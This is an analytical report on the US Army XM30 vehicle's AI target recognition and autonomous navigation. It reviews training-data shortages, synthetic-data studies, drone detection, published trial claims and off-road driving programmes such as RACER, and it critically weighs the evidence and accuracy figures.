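A detector needs training images of targets in conditions similar to those in the field, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifteen types of vehicle, seen from 8 directions, at 5 distances, at 4 times of day, in 4 kinds of weather and with 3 amounts of cover, make 28,800 combinations. One image of each would still be a small training set. The Air Force Research Laboratory uses synthetic images and scale models because there are too many operating conditions to measure. It has studied how the time of day in the training images affects performance, including under lighting that its real measurements did not cover.

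Armies can't easily photograph enemy vehicles, which are the ones they most need to recognise. Images from operations are often secret. Someone also has to label the images, which is slow when the target is a small grey blur.

The US Army has a lot of sensor data, but much of it is in poor condition. Alan Shark, an associate professor at George Mason University, describes the data as historically "siloed, unlabeled, or 'dirty'" (European Security & Defence, 2025). Groups within one Army research directorate stored images in different ways, so the directorate introduced a common file format, according to abstracts from SPIE, the optics society. Mark Kitz, an Army official, told AFCEA that early prototypes had used "very clean data sets", unlike the data from the Army's working systems. He expected to need many models, because no single one would suit every problem.

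Training data is probably an additional problem for the XM30 because its thermal camera is new. Images from Bradleys should be useful, but the older camera will not show a vehicle in quite the same way. There can't yet be a large archive of images from the new sight, which has only just reached its first prototypes.

Bradley Boyd, a fellow at the Hoover Institution, told European Security & Defence that an enemy will probably change how its vehicles look to sensors, making the images used to train a recognition model obsolete. The Army would then have to collect new images, retrain the model and send it to every vehicle, possibly over weak radio links. In 2020 it asked companies for ways to add a new target to a trained algorithm without retraining it on all the old ones.

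### What synthetic data can and cannot supply

Synthetic images are an obvious answer to the shortage. A computer can place a model of a tank in any landscape, turn it to any angle and add fog. It can also label every image perfectly, because the program sets the tank's position. Developers can change one condition at a time to see what difference it makes, and they can create images for a camera that doesn't exist yet.

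Simulated images reproduce the messy details of real ones less well. Fokkinga and colleagues measured the difference by training the same detector on different mixtures of images and testing it on real photographs. They scored it using mean average precision, a standard measure that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes and labels are right. A perfect detector scores 100.

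| Training images | Score with no real photographs | Score with 8 real photographs per type | Score with 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic images | – | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| 2,250 images simulated from 3D models | 26.6 | 77.8 | 87.9 |

The 2,250 simulated images alone gave much worse results than 120 real photographs (8 of each type). Adding the simulated images to those 120 photographs raised the score by 15 points, while adding another 240 real photographs raised it by 20. Simulated images are therefore a good supplement when real ones are scarce, but a few hundred more real photographs, if the Army can get them, may help more than thousands of simulated ones.

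Fokkinga and colleagues also tried images from an AI image generator that they had adapted to each vehicle type. When combined with real photographs, these images helped less than the 3D simulations. The generator often drew vehicles from the front regardless of the viewpoint requested. Outlines taken from 3D models corrected this and brought the best mixture to 89.3. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites two earlier comparisons in which detectors or classifiers trained on generated images did worse than those trained on real ones, and advises great caution.

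The vehicles in the Dutch test were mostly close to the camera, in daylight and easy to find, so the scores mainly measure how well the detector could identify them. The scores would probably be much lower for a vehicle two kilometres away that appears only as a blurred patch of heat.

Some synthetic training has worked better. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained a recognition system on simulated images from two programs that model radar in different ways, and it reached almost 88 percent accuracy on real radar measurements. That result doesn't transfer directly to cameras, but it suggests that part of the weakness comes from particular simulators and that combining several can help.

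### Drones and the AiTDR contract

On 10 April 2025 the simulation company Duality AI announced a contract from the Army's XM30 office in *Pioneering a Digital-First Approach, U.S. Army Contracts Digital Twin Simulation Company*. The contract supports AI Target Detection and Recognition (AiTDR), a system to spot drones that threaten the vehicle. AiTDR is separate from the target recognition that the Army promised for the first XM30s. Programme officials told Congress's auditors that they planned to add drone detection later, according to European Security & Defence.

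Duality says it supplies Falcon, a program that builds "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of real places, machines and sensors. By its account, the Army Research Laboratory's team uses Falcon to create training images and will deliver the recognition model. The magazine describes Duality's contract more broadly, as one to develop the AiTDR system itself. The model is first supposed to work while connected to the simulator, and then the team and Duality's engineers will improve both. They also plan to use Falcon to work out which sensors the vehicle needs. Falcon can imitate daylight and infrared cameras, laser scanners and radar, according to Military Embedded Systems.

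Project Linchpin, the Army's shared effort to supply AI for its sensors, works on AiTDR with the laboratory. Its goal is to deliver "trusted" AI to the Army's intelligence and sensor programmes (Patel, 2024, *The Digital Ecosystem and Project Linchpin*). DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Army set it up because separate programmes could not each afford the computers and experts to build and maintain their own models. Linchpin's process runs from collecting data to checking how a model performs in use and retraining it when conditions change. Retraining will be especially important for drone detectors, since new drones appear much more often than new tanks.

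Drones are harder to spot than vehicles, mainly because they are smaller. A drone 30 centimetres wide at 300 metres looks as wide in the image as a vehicle 3 metres wide at 3 kilometres. Flying at 20 metres a second, that drone would reach the XM30 in 15 seconds. It may also come from almost any direction, including above, so the cameras have to cover much more than the ground in front of the gun. Widening the same camera's view leaves fewer pixels for each drone.

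Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* that a drone in a thermal image may be only a few pixels with little internal detail. It also resembles a bird in size, outline and movement, whereas few things in nature resemble a tank. Telling a friendly drone from an enemy one is just as hard, because both sides in a war can buy the same commercial models.

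Liiv and colleagues tested almost the same approach that the Army has chosen, but with their own simulator instead of Falcon. They made 20,000 synthetic thermal images, trained nine versions of three kinds of detector, and tested them on 3,000 real images. For two of the three kinds, training on synthetic images alone gave worse results than training on just 100 real ones. The third kind did better with synthetic images alone, but its results with 100 real images were very poor. Every version did better when trained on the synthetic images and then the 100 real ones than when trained on the real images alone. The best result was 72 out of 100, on a stricter form of the score that Fokkinga and colleagues used.

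The researchers attributed much of the gap to the way real drones warm up unevenly. The sharp changes in brightness across real drones varied more than four times as much as in the simulated ones. The simulator also left out the contrast adjustment that real cameras make. More realistic software might reduce both problems.

The training data also included pictures of birds, to teach the detectors to tell them from drones. This helped some detectors slightly and others not at all. But the 3,000 test images contained no birds, so the experiment can't show how often a detector would mistake one for a drone. That may be the most important figure for a vehicle crew, because birds are common and attacking drones are rare on most days, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones.

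Duality says that synthetic data from digital twins can "rival and improve" results from real-world data. The experiments with vehicles and drones support the claim that adding synthetic images to real ones improves results, but they give little evidence that synthetic images can rival real ones on their own. Falcon may well be better than the simulators in those studies, but Duality's announcement gives no accuracy figures to show it. Army Recognition's *US Army Integrates AI Powered Onboard Anti-Drone System into XM30* says AiTDR has several advantages over other counter-drone systems, including the ability to detect swarms, but it also cites no tests.

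The Army can use simulation to discard bad designs cheaply and to try out camera positions before the hardware is ready, but it will need real images of drones and crows to find out whether AiTDR can tell them apart. If Falcon draws drones that are too evenly warm, a model trained on those images will still score well on other Falcon images with the same flaw. Real images from the XM30's own cameras would be best, and the prototypes that Tegler reported at Aberdeen and Fort Hood could begin to provide them if they carry the right sensors.

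## How well does target recognition work in the field?

The Army has described at least five trials of target recognition software since 2020 but does not seem to have released a detection rate or false-alarm rate from any of them. The best public figures come from researchers who test on recorded images. In one such test, a system scored almost 100 out of 100 at the distances it had trained on, but less than 40 when the vehicles were slightly farther away.

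| Trial | Sensor | Task | Comparison | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic vehicles, Fort Carson, summer 2020 | On a vehicle | Find targets and pass them to a gunner | None | Worked when stationary, not yet on the move |
| ATLAS, Aberdeen, August to October 2020 | Rotating infrared camera | Pick out targets for a gunner | Ordinary tank crew | "Three targets in the time of one", without data |
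| ATLAS on an Abrams tank, California, November 2022 | Rotating sensor on the turret | Find, track and report targets in a mock battle | None | None |
| Small drones, California, reported August 2025 | Drone camera | Search an area and follow what it found | None | Praise from a squad leader |
| Ivy Sting 2, Fort Carson, November 2025 | Drone video | Recognise an old tank at a roughly known place | None | Recognised it; faster, but no figure |
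| BAE's model, Fort Hood, planned for January 2026 | On a Bradley | Detect threats on the ground | Soldiers without the aid, according to BAE | None found |

### Trials on ground vehicles, 2020 to 2022

During the robotic-vehicle trial at Fort Carson, where two-soldier crews drove modified Bradleys, the Army also got an early look at target-recognition software. Coffman said afterwards that it "works while stationary" (Janes, 2020). Using it on the move and passing its detections to the gunner still needed work.

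When the vehicle moves, the image shakes and blurs, everything in it shifts at once, and bushes briefly hide the target, so the tracking program can easily lose it. This was a serious limit because a crew under fire will usually want to keep moving. The Army planned to try recognition software trained on synthetic data in the next experiment, at Fort Hood, according to the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*. No score from that experiment seems to be public.

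The Army's main attempt to help gunners was the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS), which it showed to reporters at Aberdeen Proving Ground in October 2020. The test vehicle had a 50 mm gun in an uncrewed turret, as the XM30 will. An infrared camera on top turned constantly to scan the range. Software picked out possible targets and showed close-ups of them along the left side of a touchscreen. When a soldier touched one, the gun swung towards that target and the system recommended ammunition. A soldier still had to pull the trigger, although ATLAS had caused a public dispute about autonomous weapons.

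A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) saw the software pick out dummy soldiers, dummy vehicles and a real pick-up truck. Fighters mount machine guns on pick-ups, but farmers use them too, so it is hard to say whether detecting the truck was a success. The reporter did not say whether the Army had put it there as a target.

In 2020, C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* reported that about 40 soldiers had tried ATLAS, most of them on a virtual-reality copy of the display. None had fired live ammunition with it. The Army was collecting opinions about the controls, and formal testing was due much later. It planned a live-fire demonstration within weeks but does not seem to have published the results.

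The best-known claim about ATLAS is that a crew can engage three targets in the time it would normally take to engage one. It appeared in a demonstration video at Aberdeen, and *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (Thompson, 2020) repeats it in a description of an Army video. Officials at Aberdeen would not tell reporters how much faster ATLAS was than an ordinary crew.

Even if the figure is right, much of the time saved could have come from features other than target recognition. ATLAS also aimed the gun and suggested the ammunition, which Abrams crews do by hand, and Breaking Defense thought the touchscreen would be an improvement even without the AI. A better test would give the same crews the same targets with the recognition software on and off, and measure both speed and mistakes.

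In November 2022, soldiers used ATLAS on an Abrams tank at Project Convergence, an Army exercise for new technology. Photographs in TWZ's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* show the tank carrying laser equipment that scores simulated hits. The exercise was more realistic than a range full of dummies, but the Army released only pictures and did not publish results.

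Norman had told companies a month earlier that the Army had demonstrated the technology under rigorous conditions. The public record of the 2020 trials does not support that claim. He may have been thinking of tests the Army has not published.

### The Ivy Sting experiments

The Army's more recent trials have mostly used drones. In one that Lafontaine described in 2025, a small drone took off, searched an area and reported what it found without further help. A squad leader called it "a game changer", but the Army gave no figures.

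The 4th Infantry Division's Ivy Sting exercises at Fort Carson test a new command network, Next Generation Command and Control. The division added target recognition at the second exercise, in November 2025. A drone filmed the artillery range, the network carried the video to a cloud computer, and software there searched it for a tank. In Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025), the division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, said his team had spent the previous week training the software on "hulks", the old vehicles that artillery crews shoot at. The software then recognised one hulk as a tank, which led to an artillery mission.

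In the transcript of his briefing, the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), Ellis said that the software had worked on a single target and that "we kind of know where that target is". Telling several targets apart was the next step. When a reporter asked how much time the software saved and how effective it had been, Ellis said that it made the division faster, but he had no measurement and gave no success rate.

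The exercise showed that a drone, a network, recognition software and artillery could work together. It was an easy test of recognition, though, because the software had been trained on the hulks on that range only days before. Ellis did not say how often the software reported a tank where there was none.

Joseph Welch, who leads the network programme, argued that false targets do little harm because soldiers can reject them quickly and no longer have to search everywhere. This fits the earlier example, in which most alerts were wrong but the alerts still saved time. His argument is more convincing for a command post than for a vehicle, where the person rejecting false targets may also be the commander, the gunner and the radio operator.

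A vehicle also can't count on a cloud computer. In *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025), Col. Chris Anderson, an Army project manager, said that AI at the strategic level has almost unlimited storage and computing, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story." An XM30 would have to run its software on board, probably with a smaller model.

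The exercises have since grown. Bradleys fired live ammunition in January 2026 (U.S. Army, *4th Infantry Division showcases Ivy Sting 4*), and the 4th Infantry Division tried the network at full scale in May (U.S. Army, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*). No public result seems to show whether the software can now tell several targets apart.

### BAE's model for the Bradley

BAE Systems, the Bradley's maker, has developed target recognition software that runs on the vehicle itself. In Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025), Don Widener, a chief technology officer at the company, compared soldiers with and without the software and said the combination of human and machine "always wins".

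He gave no data, and it isn't clear how many soldiers took part, whether they were in real vehicles, or what counted as winning. Soldiers could find more targets with the aid but also shoot at more of the wrong ones. BAE trained the model on synthetic images from its own simulation program, VBS4. If the company also ran the comparison inside that program, the result is weak evidence of how well the model works with a real camera.

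BAE planned to show the model on Bradleys at Fort Hood in January 2026, and on the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle in another Army exercise starting that month. No account of how it performed seems to be public. The closest is *Condor Rebirth protects armored units on the modern battlefield* (Williams, 2026), which describes an exercise with Bradleys at Fort Hood in late March, though this may not be the event BAE had in mind. Williams calls the exercise a success, but the success was in sharing sensor data between units, and he mentions neither BAE's model nor any recognition score. BAE's claim therefore still has no public evidence behind it. The Army had no contract for the model when Widener made the claim.

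Widener's explanation of why the Army needed a new model is more persuasive. He said the armed forces had concentrated for about a decade on images taken from above by drones and satellites. Target recognition on a Bradley has to work with a horizontal view.

A network trained only on images taken from above has learned shapes that hardly ever appear in a Bradley's sights. From above, a tank is a rectangle with a turret in the middle, and most of it is visible unless it is under trees. A camera on another vehicle captures only the front or one side. Hedges and folds in the ground hide the lower half, and the hot engine may face away. Apparent size also varies more at ground level. Vehicles below a drone are all at roughly the same distance, but a ground camera may have one vehicle at 200 metres and another at 4 kilometres, and the nearer one looks 20 times as wide.

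Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, measured the effect of a smaller change. They trained a detector on thermal images from drones, nearly all of which flew at 80 to 120 metres. The detector only had to find vehicles, not identify their type. They then tested it on two sets of images from other places. It scored 50.8 on the set with similar views and 25.6 on the set from drones flying at 5 to 20 metres.

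Adding real thermal images from both collections to the training set raised the scores to 67.5 and 52.3. Training without them had therefore lowered the first score by about a quarter and the second by about half. The low flights also used a different camera over different scenery, so the viewpoint does not explain the whole drop. But even the lowest of those drones flew higher than a Bradley's sight, and BAE was surely right to retrain.

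### Scores on recorded images

The public test closest to the XM30's task uses recordings from the Army's night-vision laboratory, which filmed vehicles in a desert at distances of 1 to 5 kilometres, by day and night. Each vehicle drove in a circle so that the camera recorded it from every side. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, trained a detector on infrared images of four of these vehicles: a T-72 tank, a lighter Soviet-designed armoured vehicle, a pick-up and an SUV.

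The detector scored 99.6 at the distances it was trained on, 1 to 2.5 kilometres, but 37.7 at 3 kilometres. At that distance it found 44 percent of the vehicles, and only about half of its detections were right. Its scores there ranged from 16 for the pick-up to 62 for the T-72.

The drop is surprisingly large, since a vehicle at 3 kilometres looks only a sixth narrower than it does at 2.5. Safdar and colleagues suggest that distance changes the background as well as the target's size and sharpness. The score of 99.6 may also have been inflated, which would explain part of the drop. The images are frames from one-minute videos, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the researchers chose test frames at random from the same videos, many would have been close copies of frames in the training set.

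The detector was fast enough, taking less than five milliseconds per image on one graphics processor. But the researchers did not analyse how its accuracy related to its false-alarm rate, which a crew would need to know.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with ordinary photographs. They trained a detector on uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on seven types with and without camouflage. The vehicles were close and easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling the types apart.

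| Test | What changed | Familiar conditions | After the change | With artificial images added | With real images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and colleagues, thermal | Slightly longer distance | 99.6 | 37.7 | – | – |
| Eker and colleagues, thermal | New places, similar view | 63.3 | 50.8 | 62.4 | 67.5 |
| Eker and colleagues, thermal | New places, much lower view | 63.3 | 25.6 | 41.6 | 52.3 |
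| Stein and colleagues, photographs | Camouflage | 86.6 | 56.8 | 69.9 | – |

The figures for added images are the best that each team achieved. All the scores are mean average precision, but the rules for accepting a box differ. Researchers compare the software's box with the correct one:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

Safdar and colleagues counted a box as correct if the overlap was at least 0.5. The other two teams averaged the score over ten minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter. The 99.6 in the first row is therefore not comparable with the 63.3 below it, and only the changes within each row are very informative.

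### Causes of error, and what helps

The Army knew about most of these problems by 2020, when, according to The National Interest, it asked companies for help with partly hidden targets, false alarms in infrared images and the shortage of data.

**Partial cover and bad weather.** In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), researchers tested 18 types of military vehicle on CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures on the internet. They hid between 0 and 100 percent of each photograph behind grey shapes. Some were solid, as if the vehicle were behind a wall, and others were scattered like rain or snow. They then calculated how much of its accuracy each model kept:

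share kept = average accuracy over all amounts of cover / accuracy with no cover

One model kept 79 percent of its accuracy when the more solid shapes hid part of a vehicle, but only 61 percent in rain and snow, because snow degrades the whole outline while a wall leaves the rest of the vehicle clear. A larger version of the model did better both in clear conditions and under cover, but it needs more computing power and electricity.

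Retraining only the last stage of one model on military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6 to 88.0 percent, but the share of that accuracy it kept in simulated snow fell from 54 to 36 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 percent before the training and 32 percent after it. An army that tested only in good weather would badly overestimate the improvement. The simulated snow was only grey dots, so real snow may affect a model differently.

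**Camouflage.** Stein and colleagues used an AI image editor to add camouflage to their training photographs. This raised the score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9, less than half the way back to 86.6. Just drawing black bars across the photographs raised it to 62.6, so a good part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles. The editor drew one kind of camouflage badly, and its images lowered the score for that kind until the team adapted the editor using real examples. These results don't show how well the method would work with a thermal camera.

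Different images can be hard for people and for software. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), people did worse when the thing covering an object had camouflage colours, and so did most transformers, a newer network design. Older convolutional networks did worst when the cover was a neutral colour. A gunner therefore can't assume that the software will have trouble only where a person would. But when a crew and its software make different mistakes, each can help correct more of the other's.

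Clutter such as warm rocks, farm machinery and burnt-out vehicles can look like targets, especially at long range. One remedy is to look for movement across several images. Safdar and colleagues compare their detector with earlier ones that were trained on vehicles at 4 to 4.5 kilometres and tested on them at 5. Two detectors that examined one image at a time scored below 4. A network built to find moving vehicles in video scored 95, well above Safdar and colleagues' own detector. This method can miss stationary targets, such as a tank waiting in ambush, and is harder to use from a moving vehicle because the whole scene shifts.

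A good decoy has the right shape, so a more detailed picture may not expose it. Combining several kinds of sensor might, because metal and plastic reflect light and hold heat differently. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) presents a set of images for testing this, with metal and plastic versions of the same tank and the same missile vehicle. The targets are tiny in these images. In one type of image, the metal tank fills about 0.02 percent of the picture, equivalent to a patch about 15 pixels across in a one-megapixel image. This is a sensible way to study the problem, but there seems to be no public evidence that combining sensors works from a moving vehicle against the decoys armies use.

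When both sides use the same vehicle, an image alone can't show whose it is. None of the public trials seems to have measured how well software combines images with reports of where friendly units are. *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2*, the contractors' account in COTS Journal of the November 2025 exercise, describes a slightly worrying process. After the recognition software identified a T-72, a second program used that result to mark the tank as hostile, and soldiers then reviewed it and decided whether to strike. This does no harm on a range where every tank is a target, but in Ukraine, where both sides use T-72s, the same rule would mark friendly ones as hostile, and soldiers would have to catch the error.

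The best-supported remedy for conditions missing from the training images is to add real images from those conditions. Eker and colleagues doubled their detector's score on the low-flying drones by adding real thermal images, of which only 1,028 came from those flights, and its score on the original images did not fall. Ellis's team did much the same when it spent a week training on the hulks at Fort Carson.

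If real thermal images are not available, ordinary colour photographs of the new place can help. Eker and colleagues used AI to turn such photographs into artificial thermal images, and combined them with plain black-and-white copies. This gave about 60 percent of the improvement expected from real thermal images on the low flights, and about 70 percent on the more familiar views. The black-and-white copies alone gave 30 and 51 percent, so images of the right scenery help a good deal even without heat information. One of the AI methods made the detector worse because it sometimes moved the vehicles away from their labels. *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (2026) reports a similar limit: synthetic images slightly improved results when added to real ones but could not replace them.

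Welch hopes models will also learn during use, from which suggestions soldiers accept and reject. This would provide real images from the place where the software is used, at little cost. But the software could also learn the soldiers' mistakes. The Army has not published a test of this approach. Images from the XM30 prototypes that Tegler reported would show only Maryland and Texas, while a detector for a winter war in eastern Europe would need images from a much colder place.

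## How does a combat vehicle navigate by itself, and how far has this got?

Software can drive a small, empty vehicle across rough country at up to 48 kilometres an hour. There is much less public evidence about heavy tracked vehicles, and seemingly none about the XM30. The gap matters because the Army has promised waypoint navigation on the first vehicles to make the driver's job easier, and that job may be the hardest in a two-person crew.

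### From points on a map to steering

An XM30 driver heading for a dip behind a ridge three kilometres away might mark four points on a digital map to lead the vehicle around a wood and along the near side of a stream. The software has to find a route between the points. The Army has not published how the XM30's software will do this, but most off-road systems work in roughly the same way.

The software needs the vehicle's position, heading and speed. A satellite receiver usually gives the position to within a few metres.

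Sensors then measure the ground ahead. RACER, an off-road driving programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, put several lidars, pairs of cameras, infrared cameras and radar on its small vehicles. They collect 4 terabytes of data an hour, according to Army Technology. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to thousands of points, which together give the shape of the ground. Cameras add colour and texture, which help tell a bush from a boulder.

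From these measurements the software builds a grid of small squares around the vehicle and gives each square a cost. Bare earth is cheap, a steep slope is expensive and a tree trunk is forbidden. The software then looks for the path with the lowest total:

cost of a path = sum of (metres on each kind of ground × cost per metre)

Suppose the direct way to the next point crosses 40 metres of tall grass, and the way around it is 90 metres of bare earth. If the software assigns a penalty of 1 per metre of earth and 3 per metre of grass, the direct way totals 120 and the detour 90, so the vehicle goes around. If the software has learned that this kind of grass is harmless and assigns it only 1.5 per metre, the direct way totals 60 and the vehicle drives through. Good driving depends heavily on getting these penalties right.

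Many systems use model predictive control to follow the path. The computer tests possible steering commands on a mathematical model of the vehicle, picks the best, carries out the first fraction of a second of it, and then repeats the process. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes a full-size off-road buggy that uses this method to steer and a simpler controller to hold its speed. The model has to fit the vehicle and the ground. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) describes trials in which a controller that ignored wheel slip wrongly predicted that the vehicle would leave the ground at the top of a slope.

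The drive-by-wire controls then carry out the commands. If the software finds no acceptable path, or sensor readings conflict about what is ahead, the vehicle slows down or stops and a person takes over. As with target alerts, engineers have to choose how much doubt justifies a response. If slight doubt is enough to stop the vehicle, it will stop for harmless bushes, but if the threshold is too high, it may drive into a ditch.

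### Why open country is harder than a road

In November 2026 the Army was preparing to test commercial self-driving cars and vans at Fort Benning in Georgia and Fort Hood. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that people were to spend the first few weeks at Fort Benning driving the approved routes to build maps for the software. A combat vehicle can't prepare like this. In open country it also lacks a road network, complete maps and driving rules, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *New machine autonomy to enable military unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs)*.

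Tall grass, for example, is difficult for a self-driving vehicle because lidar pulses bounce off it, so a field of grass can look like a low wall. The software must recognize that the vehicle can drive through the grass, but still detect any rocks hidden in it. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022), a vehicle drove through high grass while avoiding trees and ditches. An infantry fighting vehicle must also avoid its own soldiers, who may be lying in the grass.

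Self-driving software can miss thin obstacles such as barbed wire fences. Stuart Young, who managed RACER, said in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* that the software had no category for these fences. He said a bombed-out vehicle was fairly easy by comparison, because the software could go around it.

Ditches are worse because the ground itself hides them. From a distance, a sensor sees over the near edge and catches only the top of the far wall:

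visible depth of the far wall = sensor height × ditch width / distance to the ditch

A sensor 2.5 metres above the ground can see only about 12 centimetres of the far wall of a 2-metre-wide ditch from 40 metres away, and 50 centimetres from 10 metres away. A vehicle travelling at 48 kilometres an hour needs about 36 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes moderately hard. Its software therefore has to identify the ditch from those 12 centimetres, which could easily be a shadow or a small step in the ground. At 18 kilometres an hour, the vehicle can stop in about 7 metres, so it can get a much better view before it has to brake.

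The vehicle loses time when its software detects a hazard that isn't there. The vehicle in *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* normally drove at 7 to 10 metres a second but had to cross ditches at 1 to 3. If the software wrongly detects a ditch and the vehicle drives 20 metres at 2 metres a second instead of 8, it takes 10 seconds to cover ground that should take 2.5.

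Mud can look like firm earth, and lidar measures only the surface. Whether the ground will support a vehicle depends on the vehicle's weight and on recent rain. Dust reflects laser pulses and blocks a camera's view, which is a problem for any vehicle following another across dry ground. Radar works better in dust but gives a coarser picture.

Training data is scarce here too. Young told AFCEA that off-road developers will never have as much as the self-driving car industry because terrain varies too much. RACER's teams partly made up for the shortage by having the robots help train themselves. In a common version of this method, a vehicle crosses a patch of grass, its motion sensors record a smooth ride, and the software labels its earlier picture of that grass as easy ground, so nobody has to label it by hand. The teams also used inverse reinforcement learning, in which software works out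 from a human driver's choices which ground the driver prefers.

RACER's software also estimates what lies beyond the reach of its sensors. In DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026), Young compares this to a driver who doesn't brake at the top of every hill, because roads rarely end there, but slows down for traffic cones. Without such estimates, a vehicle could go only as fast as its sensors allow. But the estimates can be wrong, and open country has more sudden drops than roads do. According to Young, retraining the software for a new environment used to take weeks and now takes a day.

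### Finding the way without satellites

Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so an enemy can jam them or send false ones. A vehicle then has to work out its position from its own movement, as sailors once did from speed and compass heading.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. The computer adds up the acceleration to get speed and adds up the speed to get distance, so small errors grow quickly:

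distance error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

An acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 45 metres after five minutes and by 180 metres after ten.

Wheel sensors limit the position error from inertial sensors. They count turns and multiply by the distance covered in each turn, so their error grows with distance instead of with the square of time. They are less reliable on tracked vehicles, because tracks slip in mud and drag sideways when the vehicle turns by running one track faster than the other. Navigation software therefore combines both kinds of sensor and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable at the moment.

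Some error always remains. As a rough rule:

position error = error rate × distance since the last correction

If a vehicle's position error grows by 1 percent of the distance driven, an illustrative figure, it ends up 100 metres off after 10 kilometres without a correction. A perfect correction at the halfway point cuts that to 50 metres. Corrections every 2 kilometres, each accurate to 10 metres, keep the error from going much above 30 metres. A compass error of one degree would do more harm, because it moves the vehicle sideways by 17 metres in every kilometre, or about 175 metres over the whole trip.

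This error can send the vehicle to the wrong place, and a hundred metres is enough to miss a bridge or a cleared lane through a minefield. It will not make the vehicle hit a tree, because the sensors measure the tree's distance from the vehicle directly, without using the map. The crew also works out an enemy's map position from its own, so if the XM30's position is wrong by 100 metres, the target positions it reports to the artillery will be too.

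Software can correct the vehicle's estimated position by comparing sensor data with stored data, such as the shape of the surrounding hills with an elevation map, or camera images with aerial photographs. This works well where the landscape is distinctive and badly in flat desert or fresh snow. Fighting also changes the landscape. Young said that even the most detailed maps he could get were not good enough to show small features, and that in combat they would probably be out of date. A false match can be worse than none because it suddenly moves the estimated position to the wrong place. The XM30's crew have an advantage over a robot because they can recognise a church or a road junction and mark it on the map themselves.

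From the start, RACER limited the navigation data teams could use. They were allowed a 1:50,000 map and, when they had a signal, satellite positions accurate only to about 10 metres. By 2026 DARPA described the finished software as independent of GPS and of routes mapped in advance, but it did not say how far off the vehicles were at the end of a long drive.

Some other impressive driving depends on very accurate positioning. The buggy in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* used satellites and a correction service to locate itself to within 3.6 centimetres. It had a complete 3D model of the terrain beforehand and used no other sensors. The experiment, run at 18 kilometres an hour with a safety driver aboard, was a sensible test of steering, but it provides little evidence of how well a vehicle would cross unknown ground with its satellite signal jammed.

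### What RACER's vehicles did

For any driving trial, it is useful to know how fast and how far the vehicle went and how often a person had to help. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* counts an intervention whenever the safety operator has to brake or swerve because the software makes a poor or dangerous decision.

In the first phase of RACER, DARPA aimed for an average speed of 18 kilometres an hour with no more than one driver intervention every 2 kilometres, or about one every seven minutes. In the second phase, it aimed to double the speed with fewer interventions, according to Space War. Young wanted the vehicles to keep up with an Abrams tank, which he thought averaged about 28 kilometres an hour across country.

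The table combines Space War's figures for 2023 with those from DARPA (2022) and DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024).

| Trial | Vehicle | Distance | Speed | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Irwin, California, March 2022 | 2-ton, wheeled | Over 40 runs of about 3 km | Just under 32 km/h | No figure |
| Fort Irwin, March 2023 | 2-ton, wheeled, no driver | Over 55 runs, 396 km in all | About 40 km/h | No figure |
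| Texas, late 2023 | 2-ton, wheeled, nobody aboard | Over 30 runs of 5 to 16 km, over 240 km in all | Up to 48 km/h | No figure |
| Texas, late 2023 | 12-ton, tracked | Over 48 km, following a set route | No figure | No figure |

The Texas trial is the most impressive because neither team had worked in the area, seen any sensor data from it, or practiced before the official runs. The ground had trees, slopes, creek crossings and ditches hidden by vegetation, and the vehicles did as well at night as by day. Most of the target recognition software in the earlier tests performed much worse in unfamiliar places.

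In March 2023 the vehicles covered 396 kilometres in 24.6 hours, an average of 16 kilometres an hour, with a top speed of about 40. The average was close to DARPA's goal for the first phase but well below a tank's. Later runs may have been faster on average, but top speeds alone don't show that.

The missing intervention figures are a bigger problem. DARPA reports that the teams completed over 30 runs in Texas but does not say how many they started. Even if nothing had gone wrong in the whole 240 kilometres, by a common statistical rule we could be 95 percent confident only that failures happened less than once every 80 kilometres or so.

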